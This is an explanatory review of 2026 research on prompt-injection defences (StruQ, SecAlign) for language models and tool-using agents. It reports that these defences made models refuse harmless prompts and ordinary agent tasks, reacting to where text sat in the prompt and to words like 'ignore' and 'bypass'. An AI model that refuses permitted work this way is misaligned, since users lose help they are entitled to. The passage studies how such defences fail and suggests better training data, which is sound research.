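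Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested two defences, StruQ and SecAlign, on harmless inputs, varying one feature at a time. To test position, they put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. The original Llama-3 model refused to answer the second question 4% of the time. After training with StruQ, it refused the second question 90% of the time but the first only 6% of the time. With SecAlign, it refused the second question 34% of the time. Adding a single word common in attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%, while similar technical words had no such effect. These controlled comparisons are good evidence that the models had learned to react to position and wording.

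In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (March 2026) examined the same defences in agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. They gave the agents 97 everyday tasks, such as finding a file or checking a bank balance.

| Model | Defence | Valid first action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
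| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

At the first step, an agent has seen only its instructions and the task, so it cannot be reacting to anything suspicious in a file or web page. Models trained with SecAlign often refused to use tools they had been given, while those trained with StruQ mostly produced actions that the software could not read.

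Li and Zhao attribute all of this to surface shortcuts. That explanation fits the refusals better than the unreadable actions, which could also result from fine-tuning a small model on a narrow set of examples. Comparing the defended models with ones fine-tuned on similar data without attacks would have helped separate the two explanations. The agents could try again after a bad first step, so Llama-3 with StruQ still completed 80% of the tasks despite failing at the first step 77% of the time.

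The clearest evidence of a shortcut comes from 61 harmless technical texts containing words such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass". The original Llama-3 model refused none of them. With StruQ, it refused about 70%, whether or not the text concerned security. With SecAlign, it refused 45% of the texts about security but only 3% of the others. SecAlign had evidently trained the model to react to a combination of topic and wording, a narrower heuristic than StruQ's but still a spurious one.

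Li and Zhao also report that defence training lowered Llama-3's detection rate for malicious prompts from 83% to 37% or less. This is weak evidence about attacks in general, since they chose 160 of the 289 malicious prompts because an undefended model refused them and a defended one complied.

All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the size of these effects may be different in today's much larger models. Meta SecAlign, built on a slightly newer Llama model, left the agent's performance almost unchanged, so defence training need not do this much damage. The HANS experiment with passive sentences suggests pairing each malicious example with a harmless one that matches it in position, wording and topic, so that none of these features predicts the label by itself.
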